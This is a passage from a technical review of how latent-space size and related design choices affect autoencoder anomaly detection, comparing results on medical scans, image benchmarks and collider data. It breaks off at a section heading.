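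These examples show that a narrow code does not guarantee that an autoencoder will detect anomalies, but they do not show how often it fails. Bouman and Heskes constructed the images by searching for failures, and real anomalies may not resemble them. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the random seed, the choice of digits and the number of passes through the training data.

Very unfamiliar inputs seem to be less of a problem. Agarwala and colleagues trained MNIST autoencoders with d from 2 to 19 and gave them images of random pixels. With small codes, the output often looked like a digit. With larger codes, it looked like a pen-drawn character that was not any particular digit. The networks did not reproduce the random pixels in either case, so the reconstruction error would be large at every size. They did not measure detection, but their results suggest that d matters most for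 OOD inputs that share many features with the training data.

### Latent size in medical scans

Cai and colleagues tested their theory by training the same autoencoder with eight latent sizes on four sets of medical images. RSNA and VinDr-CXR contain chest X-rays. The anomalies in RSNA are cloudy areas in the lungs, while VinDr-CXR has 14 kinds of anomaly. Brain Tumor and BraTS2021 contain slices from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans, with tumours as the anomalies. The training sets held between 1,000 and 4,211 normal images, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives AUROC for whole images.

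| d | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.490 | 0.868 | 0.813 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | **0.871** | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | **0.826** |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 4 | **0.729** | **0.613** | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

AUROC peaks clearly at d = 4 on both X-ray datasets. On RSNA, going from 4 latent dimensions to 128 lowers it by 0.124, about six times the largest standard deviation between runs (0.021). On VinDr-CXR, an autoencoder with 64 or more latent dimensions does slightly worse than chance.

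In contrast, the two MRI curves are closer to a plateau than to a peak, although Cai and colleagues describe all four curves as rising and then falling. On Brain Tumor, the best latent size is 32, but every size from 16 to 128 has an AUROC within 0.012 of the best. The AUROC drops sharply only at small sizes, reaching 0.366 at d = 1. BraTS2021 has a similar shape with a milder drop.

They attribute the larger MRI optima to the greater variety of healthy MRI slices, which come from different heights in the head. This is plausible, but they did not measure the entropy of any of the data sets. Another possible explanation comes from the linear example, where the best size also depends on the directions in which anomalies differ from normal data. A larger code could therefore work better for detecting tumours even if healthy brain slices were no more varied than healthy chest images.

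The result of 0.366 is well below chance, and image brightness may explain it. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a larger comparison that includes the same results, also tested brightness alone as a score. On Brain Tumor, treating darker images as more abnormal gave an AUROC of 0.804, so the tumour images are usually darker. An autoencoder with one latent dimension can reproduce little more than an average brain, and it may make its largest errors on the brightest images, which here are mostly normal. The brightness difference is also a reason for caution about the high scores on this data set, since part of it may arise because some of the normal and tumour images come from different collections.

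The effect of latent size also depends on the task. For BraTS2021, Cai and colleagues also measured how precisely the error marked the tumour's pixels, using average precision, which is higher when more of the marked pixels are tumour. It was 0.361 at d = 8 (standard deviation 0.079) and 0.359 at d = 1 (standard deviation 0.051). The size that was worst for detecting whether a slice contained a tumour therefore located the tumour about as well as any other size.

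Cai and colleagues also compared their best plain autoencoders with three more complex designs, including a VAE, and reported that the plain ones performed best on all four data sets. The comparison is uneven because they chose the plain autoencoder's size from its test results but left the other designs at d = 16. The VAE also located tumours better on BraTS2021, with an average precision of 0.440 against 0.332 for the plain autoencoder.

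### Images where larger codes help

*MedIAnomaly* extends the sweep to three more data sets, with three training runs per latent size. LAG contains retinal photographs, and its anomalies are eyes with glaucoma. In ISIC2018, the normal images show ordinary moles and the anomalies show six other kinds of skin lesion. Camelyon16 contains microscope images of tissue, with tumour tissue as the anomaly.

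| d | LAG | ISIC2018 | Camelyon16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.760 | **0.758** | 0.301 |
| 64 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.317 |
| 32 | 0.751 | 0.755 | 0.346 |
| 16 | 0.790 | 0.745 | **0.368** |
| 8 | 0.808 | 0.745 | 0.361 |
| 4 | **0.833** | 0.678 | 0.345 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.640 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.610 | 0.339 |

Detection on the retinal photographs follows the same pattern as on the chest X-rays, with a peak at d = 4. On ISIC2018, however, detection improves up to the largest size tested. Most of that gain comes before d = 8, and the curve is nearly flat after that, rising only 0.013.

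*MedIAnomaly* proposes that glaucoma and lung opacities are local changes in an otherwise normal image, while a different kind of skin lesion changes the whole subject of the picture. Extra dimensions would then help the network reproduce ordinary moles but not the other lesions. This matches the last column of the linear example, where the OOD input differs only in a direction that the code never represents. Camelyon16, the only other data set with anomalies of this kind, could not confirm the idea because the autoencoder scored below chance at every size.

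Results on Camelyon16 also show that reconstruction error can perform poorly for reasons other than the size of the code. Normal tissue had larger errors than tumour tissue whether the code held 1 number or 128. Methods that reproduce finer detail did much better, and one based on a diffusion model reached an AUROC of 0.807. The experimenters suggest that the relevant differences are in the shapes of individual cells, which a small autoencoder blurs in both kinds of tissue.

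The layout of the latent code may affect detection as well as its size, d. The experimenters arranged 16 code values as a 4 by 4 grid, so that each value described one region of the image. On Brain Tumor, this gave an AUROC of 0.551, against 0.859 for an ordinary list of 16 values. They suggest that a grid gives every region equal space, even though some regions hold far more information than others. However, the grid version also had about a tenth as many parameters, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

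The other comparison kept d at 16 but changed the error measure used in training and scoring. The new measure compared features that a pre-trained image classifier extracted from the input and the reconstruction, instead of comparing their pixels. This raised the AUROC on RSNA from 0.675 to 0.875, whereas the best choice of d had raised it only to 0.729. On ISIC2018, it lowered the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.684. The best latent size may therefore depend on how error is measured.

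### Better reconstruction without better detection

If large codes fail by copying anomalies, a model can get better at reconstruction while getting worse at detection. In *MedIAnomaly*, a diffusion model that added Gaussian noise to each image and then removed it gave the most faithful reconstructions on all the data sets but the worst detection overall. It reproduced lesions as faithfully as healthy tissue.

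Larger codes also harmed detection in two 2025 studies of simulated particle collisions. In one of them, *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics*, described earlier, this generally happened with a conventional autoencoder but not with a spiking one. The study's inputs were 19 numbers per collision, mostly the momenta of jets, electrons and muons, and its anomalies were four kinds of hypothetical particle.

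The difference may come from how much information the codes can hold. Each latent unit in the spiking network either fires or doesn't at each of five steps, so a code of d units has at most 2⁵ᵈ patterns. It can therefore hold at most 5d bits, which is 20 bits at d = 4 and 60 bits at d = 12. The conventional code consists of continuous numbers and has no such fixed limit.

At d = 4, the spiking network's reconstruction error was about four times as large as the conventional one's, and yet detection was almost as good:

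| Hypothetical particle | Conventional AUROC | Spiking AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral scalar decaying to two taus | 0.737 | 0.719 |
| Charged scalar | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| Neutral scalar decaying to four leptons | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| Leptoquark | 0.852 | 0.802 |

The experimenters also varied the number of steps from 1 to 20 while keeping d at 4. More steps generally improved both reconstruction and detection, which suggests that the spiking network was still underfitting. If so, a larger code would help it for the same reason that increasing d from 1 to 3 helps in the linear example. But extra steps also let the decoder refine its output further, so the improvement may not come from the code alone.

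The other collider study has the advantage that the intrinsic dimension of its data is known from theory. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on decays of the top quark. Normally a top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, which then decays into two lighter quarks. Nine numbers describe the momenta of the three final quarks, but conservation of energy and momentum leaves only four degrees of freedom. In the anomalies, the top quark decays into the same three quarks without producing a W. The combined mass of the two lighter quarks no longer has to equal the mass of a W, which adds a fifth degree of freedom.

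The experimenters trained ten networks for each code size. They used the momenta of the quarks and, separately, the momenta of the jets that a detector would reconstruct from those quarks.

| d | Error, quarks | AUROC, quarks | Error, jets | AUROC, jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0329 | 0.845 | 0.0589 | 0.694 |
| 4 | 0.0026 | 0.942 | 0.0172 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.870 | 0.0019 | 0.549 |

Codes of five numbers had by far the lowest error on normal decays, but codes of four detected the anomalies best. The fifth number lets the network represent the property that distinguishes the anomalies. With only three numbers, the network cannot represent normal decays properly. For the quarks, a code one number too small hurt detection more than a code one number too large, while the reverse was true for the jets. The standard deviations were all below 0.01, so these differences are much larger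 than the variation between runs.

The peak at the intrinsic dimension depends on the choice of anomaly. The anomalies here had one more degree of freedom than the normal data. Ngairangbam and colleagues point out that if the anomalies lay entirely within the set of normal decays, an autoencoder should also reconstruct them efficiently. This is the non-linear counterpart of a shift along the first direction in the linear example.

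A latent space with as many dimensions as the data has degrees of freedom can still be too small because of the data's shape. The surface of a sphere has two degrees of freedom but needs three code values, just as the full circle of angles in the earlier example needed one extra value. Ngairangbam and colleagues trained an autoencoder with d = 2 on points from a sphere and found large errors around one location, even though the points there were normal. A code of three numbers removed the problem, but it can also represent points that are not on the sphere.

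Their solution is to use three numbers and rescale them so that the code always lies on a sphere, leaving two degrees of freedom. For the top quark decays, the matching shape is a pair of spheres. This raised the AUROC on quarks from 0.942 to 0.947 and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.0054 to 0.0002. On jets, the AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.732, a difference smaller than the spread between runs of the ordinary code. Adding a fifth number to the ordinary code had lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on quarks and 0.18 on jets, so the number of dimensions mattered far more here than the shape of the code.

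## Does an autoencoder need a narrow latent space at all?

An autoencoder whose code is as wide as the input, or wider, can still detect unfamiliar inputs if something else stops it from copying them. Adding noise to the code can do this, as can allowing only a few latent units to be active. Sometimes ordinary training seems to be enough. But some wide networks without such a restriction copy anomalies, especially small defects in otherwise normal images.

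### Four architectures

The usual argument for a narrow latent space is that an unrestricted autoencoder would learn the identity function, the "identical shortcut" described earlier. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) points out that most studies assume this and test only narrow autoencoders.

They removed the bottleneck in two ways. One was to make the code at least as long as the input. The other was to add skip connections, which carry the outputs of encoder layers directly to the decoder, so that information can reach the reconstruction without passing through the code. Combining these choices gives four architectures:

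| Type | Length of code | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shorter than input | No |
| B | Shorter than input | Yes |
| C | At least as long as input | No |
| D | At least as long as input | Yes |

Only type A has a bottleneck as the paper defines it. Its codes held either a tenth or half as many numbers as the input. The longest codes in types C and D were twice as long as the input for images and ten times as long for other data.

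Yong and Brintrup tested all four types with a plain autoencoder, a VAE and three kinds of Bayesian autoencoder. A Bayesian autoencoder has a probability distribution over its weights, and its score averages the reconstruction error over several sets of weights drawn from it. Two tests used images: CIFAR photographs against SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. The others used eight tabular data sets and sensor readings from a hydraulic test rig and a metal forge. The plain autoencoder had these AUROCs:

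| Normal data | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR (against SVHN) | 0.686 | 0.816 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| Fashion-MNIST (against MNIST) | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.858 |
| Eight tabular data sets | 0.819 | 0.872 | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| Hydraulic rig | 0.879 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
| Metal forge | 0.817 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.819 |

On average over all the models and data, adding skip connections while keeping the code short raised AUROC by 0.041, from 0.825 to 0.866. Lengthening the code without skip connections raised it by only 0.010.

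### A narrow layer next to the wide code

Code length had only a small effect on images because the image models' encoder had a layer of 100 units just before the code, and the decoder had a matching layer just after it. The longest CIFAR code had 6,144 numbers, but the encoder computed all of them from 100 numbers, and the decoder immediately reduced them to 100 again.

Even the shortest CIFAR code, a tenth of the input, had about 307 numbers. The 100-unit layers were therefore the narrowest point of every CIFAR model without skip connections. Type C had the same bottleneck as type A, so the small change in AUROC, from 0.686 to 0.692, is unsurprising. On Fashion-MNIST, the shortest code had about 78 numbers, so lengthening it could widen the narrowest point only to 100. The default Deep SAD networks described earlier have a similar limit.

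The tabular models are a better test of width. Each encoder layer before the code had four times as many units as the input had columns, so type C had no narrow layer. Its AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.819 for type A. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.019, so removing the bottleneck had no measurable effect on detection.

Yong and Brintrup also tested an extreme case, a Bayesian autoencoder with seven infinitely wide layers. Such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions can be calculated exactly from the training examples. Its AUROC was 0.771 on CIFAR, 0.930 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.913 on the tabular data, well above the 0.5 that an exact identity function would give. Unlike the finite image models, it had no convolutional layers, so comparing its scores with theirs does not isolate the effect of width.

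Yong and Brintrup suggest that non-linear layers, training on small batches, the optimiser and a preference for small weights all help prevent a wide autoencoder from learning the identity function. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders with wide latent spaces reproduced the nearest training example instead of the input. Such an autoencoder would reconstruct an anomaly as something like a normal example, which would produce a large error. They did not test which of these mechanisms was responsible.

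A high AUROC does not show that a network has stopped reproducing anomalies. A network could reproduce 99% of an anomaly and still detect it if it reproduced normal inputs even better.

### Skip connections can help or hurt

On Fashion-MNIST, skip connections lowered the plain autoencoder's AUROC from 0.986 to 0.912 and that of one of the Bayesian models from 0.983 to 0.712. The first encoder layer outputs 1,960 values for an image of 784 pixels, so a skip connection from that layer doesn't have to compress anything. The networks may have learned to pass on edges and strokes, which digits and clothing share.

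The gain on CIFAR is harder to interpret. Yong and Brintrup note that skip connections make deep networks easier to train, so adding them may have improved reconstruction more for the normal photographs than for the house numbers. In a VAE, they also let information bypass the noisy code. The VAE's AUROC on CIFAR rose from 0.398 to 0.822 with skip connections, which brought it level with the other models.

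The evidence is clearer for local defects. In *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections*, Collin and De Vleeschouwer (2020) used greyscale photographs of five textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten objects, such as bottles and screws. The anomalies were real manufacturing defects. They trained the same autoencoder with and without skip connections, once on clean images and once on images with an artificial stain added. The stain was an irregular ellipse in a random shade of grey, and the network had to output the clean original.

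| Training images | Skip connections | Textures | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Clean | Yes | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Stained | No | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Stained | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Without skip connections, the autoencoder blurred normal detail, which produced large errors even where there was no defect. Skip connections made the reconstructions sharp, but a network trained on clean images reproduced the defects too. Training it on stained images made it remove foreign marks while keeping the detail. The stains made little difference to the network without skip connections.

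### Limiting bits instead of width

A designer can also keep a wide code and limit how much information it carries. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (*Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, 2026) do this by adding noise to every value that passes from the encoder to the decoder. Their network takes medical images of 128 by 128 pixels and has skip connections at six resolutions, including full resolution. The decoder receives 32,768 numbers in total, twice the number of pixels in a greyscale image of that size.

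The layer first maps each number to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise has scale 1/ε, so a larger ε means less noise. At ε = 10, its standard deviation is about 0.14. The decoder can still distinguish 0 from 1 fairly reliably, but not 0.50 from 0.51. Training therefore pushes the values towards 0 or 1, which is why the method is called "quasi-binarized".

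The squashing matters because it prevents the encoder from drowning out the noise with very large values. It also gives a limit on the information in each number. That information equals the entropy of the noisy output minus the entropy of the noise. A value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, and the noise has a variance of 2/ε², so the output's variance is at most ¼ + 2/ε². For a given variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy. The information per number is therefore at most

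c(ε) = ½ ln[2πe(¼ + 2/ε²)] − ln(2e/ε) nats

At ε = 10, this limit is 1.37 nats, or 1.98 bits, per number. The noise is independent for each number, so the limits add up, and 32,768 numbers can carry at most about 65,000 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for an uncompressed greyscale image of this size. The limit holds for any encoder and decoder, as long as every path between them passes through the noise. Changing ε changes the total limit without changing the network, from about 6,200 bits at ε = 1 to 172,000 at ε = 100.

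Hanaoka and colleagues tested the network on the seven medical data sets from *MedIAnomaly*. They trained it both on clean images and on images with smooth random blobs of noise added, which it had to remove. As a control, they made the noise negligible. The table shows the mean AUROC over the seven data sets.

| Training images | Best noise level tested | Negligible noise |
|---|---|---|
| With added blobs | 0.828 (ε = 10) | 0.797 |
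| Clean | 0.805 (ε = 1) | 0.590 |

With clean training images and negligible noise, the network copied anomalies so well that its AUROC fell below 0.5 on the retinal photographs and on one set of brain scans. Increasing the noise alone recovered most of the loss, although the best result came from the tighter limit of 6,200 bits. When blobs were added to the training images, the network was already being trained not to copy everything, and the noise contributed less. With the blobs, the mean AUROC varied by at most 0.012 between ε = 3 and ε = 30, even though the information limit grows more than fivefold over that range.

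The mean AUROC of 0.828 is slightly above the best previous result in the benchmark, 0.820. The comparison is not quite even, because Hanaoka and colleagues used images with twice the width and height and chose ε = 10 based on its results on the test data. The 65,000 bits are an upper limit, and the network may use far fewer. When Hanaoka and colleagues rounded every number in the code to 0 or 1, they estimated that it carried about 14,800 bits per image, and the mean AUROC fell only to 0.812.

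The best limit differed between data sets. With added blobs, the best noise parameter was 3 for one set of chest X-rays (RSNA) and 30 for another (VinDr-CXR), whereas Cai and colleagues found that a latent dimension of 4 worked best for both. The two studies used different networks and scores, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support treating a number of dimensions as a stand-in for a number of bits.

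### Why the two studies disagree

Yong and Brintrup found that autoencoders without a narrow code usually worked well, while the control network of Hanaoka and colleagues failed badly on clean training images. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in architecture. Yong and Brintrup's "wide" image models without skip connections still had layers of 100 units. The control network passed 32,768 almost noiseless numbers to its decoder, half of them at full resolution, so it could send every pixel of a greyscale image almost directly to the output.

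The anomalies also differ in how much of the image they affect. A house number differs from a CIFAR photograph across the whole image, so small extra errors at each pixel can add up to a clear difference in score. A lesion fills only a small part of a scan, so if the network copies it, there is little reconstruction error to detect. Collin and De Vleeschouwer's results on objects fit this explanation, since skip connections lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60 when the training images were clean.

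However, this cannot be the whole explanation. Handwritten digits differ from clothing across the whole image, yet skip connections made them harder to detect. The noise helped most on the microscope images of tissue, where the anomaly is the type of tissue rather than a small mark. With added blobs, the AUROC on these images rose from 0.593 with negligible noise to 0.726 at ε = 10.

The length of training may also matter. Yong and Brintrup trained their image models for 20 passes through the data, while Hanaoka and colleagues trained theirs for at least 250, which gives a network with the capacity to copy its input more time to learn to do so. Nobody has varied the architecture, the kind of anomaly and the length of training separately. A useful first experiment would be to remove the 100-unit layers from the CIFAR models and train them for 20 passes and for 250.

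### Interval bottlenecks

Another option is to restrict which inputs the decoder can reproduce. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) does this for tables of numbers. Each latent unit learns a range of values for every column. For example, in data from a machine, one unit might cover temperatures from 20 to 40 degrees and pressures from 1 to 3 bar.

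For each column, the unit computes a membership that is close to 1 when the value is well inside the unit's range and close to 0 when it is far outside. The unit multiplies these memberships together, and the network divides each unit's product by the total over all units. The results form the code, which therefore sums to 1 and has its largest values for the units that fit the input best. The decoder reconstructs the input from this code.

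An abnormal value weakens every unit whose range it misses. Column values run from −1 to 1, and at the default settings, a value 0.2 beyond the edge of a unit's range multiplies that unit's weight, before the division, by at most 0.12. Three such values multiply it by at most 0.12³, or about 0.002. If an input lies far beyond the ranges of all units in every column they restrict, the code settles at a value that no longer depends on the input. The decoder then outputs roughly an average normal example, so the error grows with the input's distance from the normal data. An ordinary autoencoder may instead keep copying inputs at any distance.

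Diop and Plantevit varied the number of units from 5 to 300 on three data sets. AUROC levelled off well below 200 units and did not decline. As they added units, the autoencoder reconstructed normal examples better, but its errors on anomalies stayed high. Those errors would have fallen if the spare dimensions had let it copy anomalies.

They then used 200 latent units on all 48 data sets in their main comparison, which made the latent space wider than the input on 44 of them. The method had the best average rank of 23 detectors, but its lead over the next six was not statistically significant.

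The restriction does not ensure a large error for an anomaly whose values all fit within one unit's ranges, because such an anomaly does not weaken that unit. Even for inputs far outside the ranges, guaranteeing a minimum error requires a more constrained decoder, which lowered the mean AUROC on six data sets from 0.908 to 0.851.

### Sparse codes

A sparse autoencoder has a very wide code but allows only a few of its values to be non-zero for any one input. In the "top-k" version, the encoder computes all the values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The designer can therefore choose the width of the code and k separately.

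*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained image classifier. The classifier summarises each image in 768 numbers, and the autoencoder turns these into a code of 7,680 numbers, of which 128 are active. For each class of training images, the method records the average activity of the units that respond most strongly to that class. The out-of-distribution score measures how much a new image's pattern of activity in those units differs from the average pattern for the class that the classifier predicts.

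They tried codes of 3,840, 7,680 and 11,520 units, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them active. AUROC changed little across these combinations. They chose 7,680 units with 128 active because that setting had the lowest FPR95 (41%, with normal inputs counted as positives). Wider codes generally needed more active units to reconstruct the classifier's summary well.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of a classifier. They scored each image by the cosine similarity (which compares direction and ignores magnitude) between its code and the average code of its predicted class, averaged over the layers. Detection improved as the codes grew from very small sizes, but changed little beyond 1,024 units. The number of active units had a larger effect, which levelled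 off beyond 448. Karmacharya and colleagues suggest that too few active units cannot represent all the visual features needed to tell the classes apart.

Width might matter less than the number of active units partly because it has less effect on how many patterns of activity are possible. With 128 active units out of 7,680, the choice of which units are active can carry at most about 930 bits. Increasing the width by half, to 11,520, raises this limit to about 1,010 bits. Doubling the number of active units to 256 at the original width raises it to about 1,610 bits and also doubles the number of non-zero values that the decoder receives.

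These two detectors do not use reconstruction error, so their results do not show whether a sparse autoencoder would copy an anomaly. The detectors also depend on a classifier trained with labels, whose features may separate many OOD images from normal ones before the sparse autoencoder processes them.

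## What changes when the score is a distance or density in the latent space?

A distance or density in the latent space is computed from what the code contains, whereas reconstruction error measures what the code leaves out. Enlarging the latent space can therefore improve detection with a latent score even when it worsens detection with reconstruction error. A dimension that lets the decoder copy an OOD feature also lets the encoder place that input away from the normal codes. More dimensions do not always help, though, because each one adds random variation to the score and some encode properties unrelated to whether an input is OOD.

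### Distance in standard deviations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code z lies from the average normal code, in units of the normal codes' own spread. If the training codes have mean μ and covariance matrix C, it is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ))

When the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances λⱼ, the squared distance is a simple sum:

D² = Σ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / λⱼ

An offset of 1 therefore adds 0.11 to D² in a direction with variance 9, but adds 10 in a direction with variance 0.1. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) notes the same effect in factory monitoring, where the distance rises more steeply in directions along which normal readings barely vary.

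This weighting changes the result of the earlier linear example. In that example, three directions have variances of 9, 4 and 1, seven have a variance of 0.1, and the squared OOD shift is 0.5 in each direction. For normal inputs, D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The shift raises the mean by 0.5/λⱼ for each direction in the code. At d = 3, the increase is 0.06 + 0.13 + 0.5, or about 0.7, which is small next to a standard deviation of 2.4. Each of the seven remaining directions adds 5 to the mean when it is included in the code.

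| d | Rise in D² | Normal spread of D² | Rise/spread | Same ratio for reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 30.7 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 4.5 | 8.0 | none (all errors are zero) |

In this table, reconstruction error works best at d = 3, where the distance is nearly useless. The distance works best at a size that leaves no reconstruction error. If the OOD input instead differs only in the tenth direction, reconstruction error detects it at every size below d = 10, while the distance detects it only once d reaches 10. This is why the plant monitors described earlier use both statistics.

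Real networks also seem to have low-variance directions that help detection. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examines the 512 features that an image classifier computes just before it assigns a class. A classifier that used only the 9 directions of greatest variance was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 20.5% for one that used all the others. OOD images still varied more than normal ones in the low-variance directions, so directions that contain little information about an image's class can help identify it as OOD.

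### Adding a latent distance to reconstruction error

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the combination on MNIST. They trained autoencoders on one digit at a time, with ten code sizes from 2 to 798 (an MNIST image has 784 pixels), and treated the other nine digits as OOD. Their combined score divides the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error by their standard deviations on normal images, then adds them. The AUROCs for models trained on the digit 2 were:

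| d | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 32 | 0.738 | 0.932 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 128 | 0.715 | 0.871 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

Detection with reconstruction error peaks at d = 4 and then declines, while detection with the combined score stays level from 8 to 64. Denouden and colleagues explain that some OOD digits land in parts of the latent space that the decoder can reproduce but that normal digits never occupy, so the distance detects digits that reconstruction error misses. For the digit 5, however, reconstruction error did best at d = 2, with an AUROC of 0.920, and adding the distance lowered the AUROC to 0.802.

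The fall above d = 64 may come partly from a narrow point before the code, like the one in the default Deep SAD networks. If the two pooling steps each halve the width and height of the image, as the decoder's layers suggest, only 98 values reach the layer that computes the code. If that layer is also linear, the covariance matrix of a code with more than 98 dimensions has no inverse, and the computed distance depends on rounding errors. The results up to d = 64 are therefore better evidence about latent size than the results above it.

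### Dilution

Suppose every latent coordinate is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and an OOD input is shifted by four standard deviations in just one of them. The shift adds 16 to D² at any size, but the normal spread grows as √(2d). The ratio is

16 / √(2d)

which is 8 at d = 2, 2 at d = 32 and 1 at d = 128. If all the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, the AUROC falls from 0.99 to about 0.88 and then 0.75. The code still holds the same evidence, but the random variation in the other coordinates dilutes it.

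An extra dimension helps only if the OOD input is shifted far enough in it. If the existing d dimensions add G to D² in total, the new one must add at least about G/(2d), which is half the average contribution of the existing dimensions. In the linear example, each later direction adds 5, well above this threshold. A dimension in which OOD inputs look normal always adds too little to help.

The effect of dilution also depends on how the score combines the coordinates. Taking the largest coordinate, max |zⱼ|, instead of summing the squares gives an AUROC of about 0.91 at d = 128 for the same single shift. The other 127 coordinates rarely reach 4 by chance, so they obscure the shift less. However, the largest coordinate works badly as a score when many coordinates each shift slightly.

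### Collider codes of four sizes

*A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (Brand, Slabbert and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen detectors on codes of simulated proton collisions. An existing autoencoder had compressed each of the two jets in a collision into 4, 8, 16 or 32 numbers between −1 and 1, so the code for a whole collision had 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The anomalies were three kinds of hypothetical particle decay. The table gives the AUROC for all three together.

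| Score | 4 per jet | 8 per jet | 16 per jet | 32 per jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate | 0.468 | 0.866 | 0.719 | 0.500 |
| Length of code | 0.516 | 0.721 | 0.791 | 0.833 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.865 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The largest coordinate worked best as an anomaly score at 8 dimensions per jet, where it ranked fourth of the sixteen detectors without any training of its own. Brand and colleagues suggest that a tight bottleneck forces an anomaly to push one or more coordinates to their limit, while a wider one spreads the signal over many coordinates. The results for the length of the code vector fit this explanation, since length combines small shifts across coordinates and its performance kept improving as the number of dimensions grew.

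The account doesn't explain the result at 4 dimensions per jet, where the bottleneck was tightest and using the largest coordinate as the score did slightly worse than chance. The peak at 8 dimensions may therefore be partly specific to the codes at that size. The two distance scores that adapt to the normal data changed little between 8 and 32 dimensions, so most of the sensitivity to latent size came from the simpler scores.

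The study is named after its model, a VAE built from spiking neurons with an update rule based on the behaviour of a quantum bit. The VAE takes the collision codes as input. Its AUROC stayed between 0.813 and 0.840 across the four sizes, lower than that of the nearest-neighbour distance at each size. Its advantage was resistance to noise, which also exposed a weakness of the Mahalanobis distance.

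### Spurious sensitivity

A detection score has spurious sensitivity if it responds to variation unrelated to whether an input is OOD. For example, if a model is trained on photographs of dogs, a small code might capture only the animal's shape, while a larger one also captures the background, the texture of the ground and the camera's noise. With the larger code, a dog on an unusual carpet could lie further from the normal codes than a cat on ordinary grass.

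The choice of distance determines which irrelevant details affect the score most. Euclidean distance gives the most weight to coordinates that vary widely, such as background colour in a varied set of photographs. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this, but it magnifies differences in coordinates that barely vary in the training data. If nearly every training photograph came from the same camera, a small change in noise from a different camera could produce a large distance.

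Brand and colleagues observed this second effect when they added noise to the test codes at 16 dimensions per jet, scaling the noise in each coordinate to that coordinate's normal spread. The nearest-neighbour distance kept 91% of its original AUROC, but the Mahalanobis distance kept only 58%, which left its AUROC near chance. The Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive to this noise because it divides by the variance along combinations of coordinates, and some combinations vary far less than any single coordinate does. The spiking VAE kept 95%, but its AUROC under noise was 0.79, slightly below the nearest-neighbour distance's 0.80.

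Distance scores failed on CIFAR-10 when Ascarate and colleagues treated nine of its ten classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, without using class labels. Averaged over the ten choices of anomaly class, the AUROC was about 0.5 at best. For some classes it fell below 0.5, meaning the anomalies tended to score as more normal than the normal test images. This happened with distances between raw images and with distances between codes. They suspect that the randomly changing backgrounds caused the failure, but they did not test this by holding the backgrounds fixed.

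These experiments show that irrelevant variation can ruin a distance score, but not that it explains why a particular score declines as d grows, because neither measured what the extra dimensions encoded. *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2023) does vary the latent size, for a detector that uses an autoencoder during training. A larger latent space improved the detection of characters from many alphabets but worsened the detection of handwritten letters, clothing and blank images. The method therefore combines autoencoders of several sizes for data other than MNIST.

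### Codes on a thin shell

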